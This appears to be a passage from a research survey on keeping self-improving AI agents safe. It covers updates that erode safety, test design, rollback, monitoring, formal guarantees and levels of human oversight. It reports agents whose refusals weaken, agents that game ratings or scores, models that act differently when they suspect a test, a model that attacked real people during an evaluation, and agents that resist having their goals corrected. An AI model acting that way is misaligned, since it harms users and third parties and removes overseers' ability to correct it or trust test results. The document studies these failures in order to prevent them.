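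A change can also be safe when the loop accepts it and become unsafe later. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks its permission before every protected action. To save money, a later version stores the answer and checks again only when its access token gets a new version number. This version passes every test. The service then introduces delegated permissions, which someone else can withdraw without changing that number, so the agent keeps acting after its permission is withdrawn. The original version is still correct because it checks every time.

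### The arithmetic of many updates

Suppose that each update preserves a constraint with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The constraint then survives 100 updates with probability

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

A constraint has a 95% chance of surviving 100 updates only if each update has at most about a 1 in 2,000 chance of breaking it. Most systems also have more than one constraint. If a system has ten, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of surviving an update, the chance that all ten survive is about 99% for one update and 37% for 100.

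Real updates are not independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower. It is higher if the risk is concentrated in some loops. Suppose half of all loops edit only parts of the system that can't affect the constraint, while in the other half each update preserves it with probability 0.98. The average for the first update is still 0.99, but the constraint survives 100 updates in 57% of loops. Later updates may also restore a lost constraint. If each update preserves the constraint with probability 0.99 and restores a lost one with probability 0.1, the constraint is in place about 91% of the time in the long run, though the system acts without it between each loss and repair.

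A safety constraint is less likely to survive if the loop favours changes that break it. Suppose that 1% of proposed changes break the constraint, and that these are twice as likely to be promoted because they save time. They then make up 1.98% of promotions, and the constraint has only a 14% chance of surviving 100 promotions. Early results are also misleading when the damage is gradual, since a model whose refusals weaken slightly in every round may pass its safety test for 50 rounds and then start to fail.

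### Refusals that weaken without an attack

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that ordinary training can weaken a model's refusals. According to Pu and colleagues, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model on harmless data for one pass. They tested the models before and after on 330 requests from 11 prohibited categories, and the models complied more often after training. People ran this single update, but many self-improvement loops include the same kind of step.

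*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar effects in systems that change themselves and called the problem misevolution. In one experiment, a coding agent based on a Qwen model with 480 billion parameters repaired software over three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped, while its weights stayed fixed. With these notes in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of a set of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% without them. The share it fulfilled rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

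Another loop rearranged the steps an agent used to solve programming exercises. The best arrangement produced three answers and combined them into one. After this seemingly harmless change, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request is often the most harmful one.

The timing of the decline differed between systems. When models trained on tasks they had set themselves, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour was stable for 50 rounds but collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and adopted the rule that refunds bring high ratings. A loss rate averaged over the early rounds would not have predicted the collapse.

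Simple fixes helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references instead of rules raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to the combining step raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

#### A comparison with an agent that stays the same

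*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared each self-modifying agent with an otherwise identical agent that couldn't change itself. The agents were personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records and finances. In the first phase, the self-modifying agent did everyday tasks and could use feedback to rewrite its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then froze it and gave both agents new tasks, all of which they could complete safely.

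The modified agents completed 47.2% of these tasks and their twins 35.7%. The modified agents also broke a safety rule in 316 of 720 tests, while the twins broke none. That contrast exaggerates the effect, because the researchers had searched for tests on which the unmodified agent stayed safe. Across all drafts of the tests, the modified agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the twins 833 times (24%). This comparison is fairer, but the researchers were still looking for failures caused by self-modification, so neither figure estimates how often failures would happen in ordinary use.

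Self-modification also removed some failures. In 242 of the drafts only the unmodified agent failed, compared with 514 in which only the modified one did. The new failures often came from applying a useful habit too broadly. One agent, for instance, wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if the caller asked it to. Changes to tools led to failures in 56% of the selected tests, compared with 39% for changes to instructions and 37% for memory.

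#### Flaws that later rounds do not remove

Further rounds on good tasks do not necessarily remove a flaw. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) tested this in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which planted benchmark tasks led to an insecure habit. The habit persisted through further rounds on clean tasks in all three coding agents studied, including Hyperagents. The clean tasks neither rewarded nor penalised the habit, so nothing in the loop selected against it.

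Further rounds on a general security benchmark did not remove the flaw. Tests that researchers built with knowledge of the flaw removed it completely from one agent and partly from the other two. A self-improvement loop may therefore be unable to remove a problem that nobody has identified.

### A separate test for each constraint

The most direct safeguard is to make safety a condition of promotion instead of one part of the score. Suppose that a score gives 90% of the weight to completed tasks and 10% to safety. A change that raises task completion by 5 points and lowers safety by 40 points then raises the score by half a point. A separate test for each constraint would reject it. If $C_i(B)$ is the rate at which candidate $B$ respects constraint $i$, and $c_i$ is the lowest acceptable rate, the rule is

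$$\text{promote } B \text{ only if } V(B)>V(A)\ \text{ and }\ C_i(B)\ge c_i \text{ for every } i$$

The limits $c_i$ should stay fixed, so that small losses can't add up from one version to the next.

Each constraint also needs a matching test that the system still does legitimate work, because a system that refuses everything never does anything forbidden. Pu and colleagues cite an experiment in which memories of past refusals made a web agent take fewer unsafe actions but also refuse acceptable requests more often.

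Zhang and colleagues tested separate acceptance conditions in a loop that edited small programs controlling access to files, tools and user data. The programs started out correct, and the loop tried to reduce the resources they needed to run. The main experiment compared eight versions of the loop in 288 matched sets of 12-round runs. When the loop ran all the authorization tests from the first round, the final programs were all fully correct and needed on average over 43% fewer resources to run, not counting testing. Strict safety tests therefore left room for useful improvement, at least on tasks where a program can check for violations.

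Starting the full tests late worked much less well. Other versions of the loop ran only some of the tests for the first three rounds and all of them from the fourth. When each edit in these versions started from the current program, only 33.3% of the final programs were safe on the tasks that involved user consent.

A constraint test also has to be large enough to catch rare violations. If a system breaks a rule in 1% of cases, 100 independent tests will miss the problem 37% of the time, and 300 will miss it 5% of the time. A loop should reject a new feature when the evidence of improvement is weak, but it should not assume that a constraint has survived just because the evidence of harm is weak.

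### Retesting old versions under current rules

Many loops keep an archive of old versions with their scores. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) warns that when safety or permission rules become stricter, these scores can go out of date, and unsafe versions can stay in use unless the loop retests them.

Zhang and colleagues measured this by introducing the delegated permissions from the earlier example after eight rounds of 48 runs. They used archive and selection code from two existing systems, one of them the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some runs kept the old scores, while others retested the archived programs under the new rules before continuing. After 60 edits, the results were:

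| Scores used for selection | Unsafe on the original tests | Unsafe on new combinations of events | Fully correct on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored scores | 22 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Refreshed scores | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

In all 22 runs where stored scores preserved an unsafe program, the archive already contained a correct one. Finding the fault and writing a repair was not enough, because the selection rule still chose the old program. The three failures that remained after retesting involved combinations of events that the test suite did not include.

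Safety also depends on which version the loop retests. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues retested only the program that the improver would edit next, and the program in use was unsafe just as often as before. When they retested the program in use, it was safe on the original tests even if the next edit started from an unsafe program.

To check that new versions keep old abilities, Pu and colleagues recommend setting some tasks aside and running them on successive versions. They also recommend checking that earlier repairs still work after later changes, so a test for a past failure is worth keeping after the failure has disappeared.

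### Records of where each change came from

When a test reveals a fault, somebody has to find everything that inherited it. Deleting the source may not be enough. Pu and colleagues describe an attack in which contaminated experience became part of a separately stored skill, which remained active after the original record was gone.

They recommend recording each component's source, the version it came from, the version that reviewers approved, its permissions and the other components that depend on it. An operator can then isolate a bad change and its descendants. The records can also help find the cause of a failure. Das and colleagues could attribute failures to self-modification as a whole, but attributing them to one tool would require a copy of the agent that differed only in that tool. Good records make it possible to build such a copy.

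There is less evidence for records than for retesting. Pu and colleagues cite one system, designed for networks of small devices, that combined records of origin with deletion and later audits. It reduced the return of deleted influences but was somewhat less useful as a result. Nobody has tested it on individual language-model agents, and because it combined several measures, it is unclear how much the records contributed.

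### Rolling back to a version that passes

A loop that rejects every new candidate normally keeps the current version. If that version has also failed its safety test, the loop keeps running a version with a known fault. Zhang and colleagues gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same 42 failed programs to repair. In the first round, every repair GPT proposed failed for six of the programs, and every repair Sonnet proposed failed for eight. In all of these cases, keeping the current program left it unsafe, while returning to the original made it safe. Returning to the original was bound to work in this experiment because the original had passed every test, but many loops still keep the current version.

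An old version is a safe fallback only if it passes the current tests. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried a rule that searches the archive for such a version and pauses the system if there is none. This rule, like full testing from the first round, produced fully correct programs that cost on average over 43% less to run than the originals.

A self-improvement loop also needs a rule for choosing which version to edit next. With three weaker editing models and the same 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds when the improver kept editing the failed version, compared with one when it edited the original. Stronger models repaired most of the failed versions whichever version they edited. Restarting from the original discards any useful changes made since, so it makes most sense after several repairs have failed.

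Rolling back to an earlier version restores the system but can't undo actions the system has already taken, such as sending a message to the wrong person. The versions between the first and the last therefore also need to be safe.

### When the improver changes

Tests that suited one improver may not suit the next. An improver that has only edited prompts can't introduce an insecure tool, so its operators may never have tested for one. Pu and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the safety checks after each change to the improver, on both the improver and the versions it then produces. They also recommend keeping final approval, permissions and recovery outside the part of the system that the improver can edit. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* adds that a modified version should never be able to give itself wider access to files, networks or other programs than its parent had.

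This safeguard has the least evidence behind it. Zhang and colleagues kept the improver fixed, as did most others who have studied safety across versions. A suitable experiment would extend the swap test by having an earlier and a later improver work on identical systems for several rounds. Researchers would then compare the rates of safety violations as well as the gains.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that such tests should also measure whether people can still correct the system. A system might change how it learns so that it still responds to task rewards but hardly responds to corrections. Its behaviour would look fine until somebody tried to change it. One test is to give copies of successive versions the same few corrections and measure how far the effect spreads to new cases. So far the argument rests on theory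 and a small artificial study.

### Training that resembles the test

All these safeguards depend on the safety tests, and a system can learn to pass a test without becoming much safer elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic in which this happened. The main test puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it could achieve its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

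Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. They regard training on cases like the test as risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

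The same pattern appeared in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on this kind of data, and it almost never resorted to blackmail on the test. But in situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

A self-improvement loop can effectively train on its safety tests without anyone intending it. This happens when the improver sees which cases failed and writes a fix for each, over many rounds. New cases of the same type may not reveal the problem, because the fixes may work for that whole type but fail on others. An audit hidden from the improver therefore needs different kinds of situations as well as new examples.

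### Safety training that carries over

Kutasov and colleagues also found training that did carry over. They wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. These conversations differ considerably from the test, where the model faces the dilemma itself and can act on it. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the test result as much as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on advice also did best in the separate audit.

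Much of the reduction in misbehaviour came from the quality of the reasoning. To produce the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour after training was 19% instead of about 1%.

Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, although few of these texts resembled the test. In one experiment, training on a large set of them reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations also improved the model's behaviour in tests that involved tools, even though the model didn't need the tools in those conversations.

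In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of the desired behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. Training on these documents also substantially reduced misbehaviour in tests like Anthropic's.

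The gains in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments persisted through later reinforcement learning, during which alignment improved further. This is the most relevant result for a self-improvement loop because it shows that safety need not decline each time a model learns something else. Shao and colleagues' repairs were much less successful, perhaps because they came after the damage or because they were small. The two groups used different models and methods, so their results can't be compared directly. Kutasov and colleagues also tested only a few training stages that people had designed, which is very different from testing 100 updates chosen by a loop.

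### Models that suspect a test

Safety tests may also become less informative as models get better at recognising them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested could distort comparisons between versions. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of cases when it believes the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of evaluation cases, the measured violation rate is 2%. If the next version differs only in suspecting a test in 96% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.4%. Safety appears to have improved fivefold, although behaviour in real situations is the same.

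The 96% figure alone does not show that the results were misleading, because a model that suspects a test may behave the same way as one that doesn't. An operator can compare how often violations occur in runs where the model mentions a possible test and in runs where it doesn't. But at a 96% rate, only about 40 of 1,000 runs would lack such a mention.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident during an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats, the model frequently used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved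 similarly.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A promotion rule should therefore block any candidate that commits a violation, whatever the candidate believed, and give less weight to a pass if the candidate suspected a test.

Monitoring a system during use avoids some of these problems, because the situations are real. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning and flags signs of risk. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs from Kimi K2.5 and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures caused by changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those caused by changed tools, because an agent can reason harmlessly and then call a faulty tool. A loop that lets agents write their own tools therefore needs to check the tools and their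 outputs as well as the reasoning. AISI's pre-release tests also indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

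## Proofs and capacity limits as guarantees

Tests and monitors only sample what a system does, so they can miss a rare fault or one that appears only outside tests. A mathematical guarantee can cover every case if its assumptions hold. Researchers have looked for such guarantees in logic, decision theory and learning theory.

### Rewriting only after a proof

The Gödel machine that Schmidhuber proposed starts with two programs running side by side. One works on the task, and the other searches for a proof that some rewrite of the software would be worth making. The machine tries to maximise its expected reward over the rest of its lifetime:

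$$u(s,\text{Env})=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\;s,\text{Env}\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's current state, $\text{Env}$ is the state of its surroundings, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $T$ is the end of its life. The machine carries out a rewrite once it has proved that

$$u(\text{rewrite now})>u(\text{keep the current program})$$

The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

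Keeping the current program means continuing to search, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrites the search might find. Suppose a rewrite would add 5 units of reward but end a search that has an even chance of finding a rewrite worth 20. Continuing to search is worth 10 units on average, so the machine shouldn't be able to prove that it should make the first rewrite. For this reason Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal, though only relative to the machine's axioms and its initial search method.

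The axioms describe how the hardware works, what resources actions use and what rewards they bring, how the environment may respond, the rules of arithmetic and probability, the initial software, and the utility function $u$. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that people can write all this down formally and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. The axioms must also be true for a proof to guarantee that a rewrite helps in reality. For example, the agent in the previous section stored its permissions and checked them again only when its access token changed. Given the axiom that every withdrawal of permission changes the token, a Gödel machine could have proved that this rewrite was harmless. That axiom became false when the service introduced delegated permissions, so the proof would no longer have shown that the rewrite was harmless.

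Schmidhuber responds to doubts about proof in an uncertain world by arguing that the axioms can include probabilities, so the machine only has to prove claims about expected reward. The machine then doesn't need to predict each outcome, but someone still has to supply probabilities that describe the world accurately.

#### Why nobody has built one

Some useful rewrites have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore improvements that depend on them. Schmidhuber replies that people couldn't prove those improvements either. He also points out that a proof need not calculate the two utilities, only show which is larger. For example, it may be easy to prove that a rewrite is better if it doubles the speed of a subroutine and has negligible drawbacks.

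The search is extremely slow. The initial searcher tries short proof-writing programs, giving each a share of the time equal to its prior probability $P(w)$. If a suitable program $w$ needs $f$ steps, the search takes on the order of $f/P(w)$ steps. With 20 possible instructions, a program 30 instructions long has a probability of $20^{-30}$, which multiplies the search time by about $10^{39}$. The machine may replace this searcher with a faster one, but it must first use the slow one to find a proof.

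Better theorem provers would make proofs faster to find, but they would not supply the axioms. Nobody knows how to write axioms that connect a language model's billions of weights to its success on real tasks. No full implementation of the Gödel machine exists. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark scores instead of proofs, and the Statistical Gödel Machine uses statistical tests.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

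A rewrite that installs a new proof searcher raises a further difficulty, because the machine must judge decisions that its successor will base on proofs nobody has found yet. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They called an agent "tiling" if it approves building agents much like itself, with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats.

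Let $T$ be a formal system that includes arithmetic, and let $\Box\varphi$ be the statement, expressed in $T$, that $T$ proves $\varphi$. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in $T$ that it is safe. The agent considers building a more powerful successor that follows the same rule.

1. The agent cannot check the successor's actions one by one in advance, because it wants a successor that can find actions it cannot find itself.
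2. It can reason about the rule instead. If the successor takes action $b$, then $T$ proves that $b$ is safe.
3. To conclude that $b$ really is safe, the agent must prove within $T$ that $\Box(b\text{ is safe})\rightarrow b\text{ is safe}$.
4. By Löb's theorem, if $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$, then $T$ also proves $\varphi$. The agent can therefore complete step 3 only for actions that $T$ already proves safe without any appeal to the successor's reliability.

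The agent needs step 3 for every action the successor might take. If $T$ proved $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$ for every statement $\varphi$, this would include the case where $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem $T$ would then prove 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$, and add to $T$ the assumption that $\varphi$ is false. The enlarged system can then prove that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$. $T$ fails to prove $\varphi$ exactly when the enlarged system is consistent, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. It must therefore be inconsistent, so $T$ proves $\varphi$.

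Schmidhuber argues that a proof in favour of one rewrite also covers all the later rewrites it leads to. This is true of any proof the machine finds from true axioms. But when the later rewrites depend on the proofs of a new proof searcher, Löb's theorem rules out the most natural way of finding such a proof.

#### Partial answers

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker proof system. An agent that uses $T$ plus the assumption that whatever $T$ proves is true can build a successor that uses only $T$. That successor must then build one that uses an even weaker system, so a chain that starts ten levels up ends after ten generations.

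Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, built software for HOL4, an existing theorem prover, that can move from "this statement is provable" to the statement itself. The software assumes that a large cardinal exists, which is an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of mathematics can't prove it exists. This assumption lets the prover build a model of its own logic and reason about what is true in that model.

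*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that an agent can simply believe, outside its formal logic, that the logic is sound, and then accept proofs from any source. One reply is that the logic and the belief together form a new system, which justifies trust in the old logic but not in itself. The agent can then delegate to agents that use the old logic, but the problem returns when it wants a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

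Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called the wider problem of how an agent can reason reliably about its own future versions Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces their paper on it. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes what goes wrong with attempts to build in trust in future versions. The strongest versions of this trust produce contradictions, while weaker ones allow endless procrastination. For example, an agent that must press a button at some point can leave it to its successor, which it trusts to get the button pressed. Each successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

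A more promising approach does not require proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can consider its successor's conclusions very likely to be true without proving that they must be. Armstrong did not show that these agents would approve successors like themselves, but the paper sketches results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

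Today's self-improvement loops accept changes based on tests, so Löb's theorem doesn't block them. Even a loop that required proofs could send each new proof to a fixed checker instead of trusting the successor in advance. People would then have to trust the checker and keep the system from replacing it.

### When an agent keeps its goal

A successor that reasons well may still pursue a different goal. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that intelligent systems will tend to protect their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system also pursue it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when this argument holds.

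In their model, each action has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it chooses the policy or the utility function that it will use at the next step. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each step counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. They compare three ways for an agent to value its future:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then.
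- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but predicts its future actions as though self-modification had no effect on them.
- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, and predicts what its modified self would actually do.

One of their examples is a chess program that finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with the constant 1. Suppose that $\gamma=0.9$ and that normal play earns 0.5 per move on average. The replacement would not change the current move, but afterward the program would have no reason to play well and would earn only 0.1 per move by the original standard.

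| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps it |

For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues proved that self-modification never makes its choices worse by its original standard. Let $Q_1(h,a)$ be the expected value, judged by the original utility function, of taking action $a$ after history $h$. If the initial policy $\pi_1$ is optimal, then every later policy $\pi_t$ satisfies

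$$Q_1(h,\pi_t(h))=Q_1(h,\pi_1(h))$$

on every history that the agent actually reaches. To see why, suppose that an agent acting optimally installs a policy that would choose badly after some observation. The model gives every observation a positive probability, so installing that policy has a lower expected value than keeping $\pi_1$. An optimal agent would therefore not have installed it.

Hibbard showed in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent that modifies itself only when this brings a strict gain will not change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues also allow modifications that bring no gain, such as replacing one policy with an equally good one, and prove that all of these are harmless too.

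The theorem assumes a perfect planner that knows how each modification would change its later behaviour. It also assumes that modifications affect what the agent observes only through its actions. The agent's own beliefs about the world determine how value is measured, so the result offers no protection if those beliefs are wrong. The theorem doesn't stop the chess program from tampering with the board so that it appears to win. No current language model is known to meet these assumptions.

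The theorem is reassuring only if the original goal was right, because a realistic agent will resist people's attempts to correct a goal they specified incorrectly. It may also turn off a process meant to refine its goal over time, or stop exploring when exploration lowers its expected reward.

The distinction between the agents has a practical use. A loop that scores each candidate with the candidate's own revised tests is like the hedonistic agent, and it can end up like the game-playing agents that gave themselves perfect scores. Scoring both the current version and the candidate with the old tests is closer to the realistic agent's method.

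### When a changing system can still learn

The results so far take the agent's beliefs as given, but a self-improving system has to learn from limited data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when a system can change itself and still be guaranteed to learn from examples.

The analysis uses the standard theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A predictor is a rule that assigns a label to each input. A family of predictors is PAC learnable if some fixed number of examples is enough to find, with high probability, a predictor almost as good as the best in the family. The same number must work for every distribution of the data.

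The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures a family's capacity as the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. Rules of the form "yes to every number above some cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1. Such a rule can label a single number either way, but it can't label 3 yes and 5 no. Polynomials of degree $d$, whose sign gives the label, have a VC dimension of $d+1$.

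A self-modifying system may move between families, for example by raising the degree of its polynomials. Wang and colleagues therefore consider the union of all the families that the system's acceptance rule could let it reach. They prove that this union is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

If the dimension is at most $K$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor's error on $m$ random examples is close to its true error $R(h)$:

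$$|R(h)-\hat R(h)|\le c\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

Here $\hat R(h)$ is the measured error and $c$ is a constant. Because the limit applies to all the predictors at once, the predictor with the lowest measured error is close to the best, and more examples bring it closer.

If the dimension is infinite, then for any $m$ there are $2m$ inputs that the reachable predictors can label in every possible way. Suppose these inputs are equally common and a coin toss decides each label. After $m$ examples, the learner has seen at most half the labels and can do no better than chance on the rest, so its expected error rate is at least a quarter. Yet some reachable predictor gets every label right. So no number of examples is enough for every distribution.

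Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is classical. Their contribution is to apply it to everything the system could become, because limiting each version separately isn't enough. A loop that can move to any program has an infinite VC dimension, even though each fixed program has a VC dimension of 0 because it labels each input in only one way.

The changes that matter here are those that enlarge the family of models the system can learn. Adding layers, tools or a searchable memory can do this, while changing the learning rate alters how the system searches the family. Wang and colleagues show that a system can keep accepting such enlargements until it is no longer guaranteed to learn. Their proof assumes that the system's objective rewards capacity for its own sake and that the system can always add more without fitting its data worse. Without that reward, such growth is possible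 but not guaranteed.

#### The Two-Gate rule on a small problem

Wang and colleagues propose the Two-Gate rule to keep the reachable family within limits. The operator fixes a family with a VC dimension of at most $K$ before looking at the validation data. The loop accepts a change only if the new version stays inside that family and lowers the validation error by at least $2\varepsilon+\tau$. The margin $\varepsilon$ comes from the formula above, applied to the validation set, and $\tau$ is the smallest real improvement the operator wants.

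Suppose a loop may use polynomials up to degree 9, so $K=10$. It has 10,000 validation examples, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\tau$ is 1 percentage point. If the constant $c$ is set to 1 for illustration, $\varepsilon=\sqrt{13/10{,}000}$, or 3.6 points, so a change must lower the validation error by 8.2 points. The current version has degree 3 and an error of 30%.

| Candidate, in order | Validation error | Inside the family? | Gain over the current version | Decision |
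|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 5 | 21% | Yes | 9 points | Accept |
| Degree 7 | 18% | Yes | 3 points | Reject |
| Degree 12 | 8% | No | 13 points | Reject |

The original version's true error is at least 26.4% and the degree-5 version's is at most 24.6%, so the first change is a real improvement if the margin holds. The other two changes may well be improvements too, but the rule rejects them. In the earlier example with 10,000 test tasks, the statistical rule REUSE needed a gain of only about 1.2 points in its first round. But Two-Gate's threshold stays the same however many changes the loop tests, because the margin already covers the whole family.

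The guarantee requires independent examples from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover an agent whose tasks change as people use it. It also requires that the system can't weaken the gates. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the gates fixed, enforcing them from outside the system, or requiring each change to them to pass another gate. They acknowledge that the last option leads to a regress, which they don't claim to solve.

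### Capacity bounds and large neural networks

A system with a fixed amount of memory always has a finite VC dimension. If $B$ bits describe everything about it that can change, it has at most $2^B$ versions, so its VC dimension is at most $B$. For systems that cannot acquire more storage, the size of this limit therefore matters more than whether one exists.

For large neural networks, that limit is far too big to be useful. A model with 4 billion 16-bit weights has 64 billion bits. With a million validation examples, the formula gives a margin of about 250, although an error rate can't exceed 1. A margin of 5 percentage points would require a capacity of about 2,500.

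Large networks nevertheless often do well on new data. Wang and colleagues attribute this to regularities in the data and to the way training favours some solutions over others, but they argue that these effects are not guaranteed in every case for a system that can keep enlarging itself. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it gives an operator little help in judging a large network, because a bound that provides no guarantee does not show that the network will fail.

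The bound is tighter if the loop can edit only a small part of the system. Suppose the weights stay fixed and the loop can change only a 32-token prompt, with 100,000 possible tokens at each position. There are $10^{160}$ such prompts, so the capacity is at most about 530. With a million examples, the margin is 2.3 points, which is strict but usable. Bertran and colleagues found that descriptions of this length were enough to reproduce most of their research agents' results, so restricting the loop to a small part of the system need not prevent useful progress. The validation tasks must also be new to the fixed model.

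Wang and colleagues apply the same theory to safety in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They argue that if a system's capacity is large compared with the number of corrections people give it, it can learn each correction as an exception without changing its general behaviour. Too little capacity can also do harm, because a system might discard concepts such as consent or deception that it needs to understand a correction. An upper limit on capacity is therefore not enough to keep a system correctable.

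### What each guarantee depends on

| Approach | What it guarantees | Quantity | Main assumptions | Who must check them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Each rewrite is better than continuing to search | Expected reward, as the axioms define it | The axioms are true and the utility function is right | Whoever writes the axioms |
| A stronger system that trusts a weaker one | The successor's proofs lead to true conclusions | Truth of the statements proved | The stronger system is sound | Logicians, from outside the system |
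| Realistic agent | Later choices are as good as the original policy's | Expected value under the original goal and the agent's beliefs | Perfect planning and correct prediction of its own changes | The agent's designers |
| Two-Gate rule | Each accepted change lowers the error by at least $\tau$, with high probability | Error rate on a fixed distribution | Limited capacity, independent data and protected gates | The loop's operator |

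None of these guarantees covers a safety constraint unless people write it into the axioms, the goal or the definition of an error. Every row also leaves something for people to check. For example, an automatic checker can confirm that a proof follows from its axioms, but not that the axioms describe the world accurately.

Proof is most practical for narrow claims, such as the claim that a faster routine always returns the same result as the old one. People can state such a claim exactly, and a fixed checker can verify the proof, so no one has to trust the system that wrote it. Claims about how a whole agent will perform on open-ended work still depend on evidence from tests and use.

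## Deciding how much of the loop may run without people

Somebody has to read that evidence and decide what to do with it. In a small self-improvement loop, one person can review every proposed change before it takes effect. As the loop gets faster, the operator has to find more reviewers, slow the loop down or let some changes take effect without review.

### Three levels of autonomy

| Level | What accepts a change | What people can still catch | What people will probably miss |
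|---|---|---|---|
| People approve each change | A reviewer, after the automatic tests | A harmful change that no test covers, before it takes effect | Small losses spread over many changes |
| People audit an automatic process | The promotion rule | Faults that recur, and declines between audits | A rare fault, until later versions have inherited it |
| No person reviews changes | The promotion rule | Failures that appear in use or set off an alarm | Anything that nobody thought to monitor |

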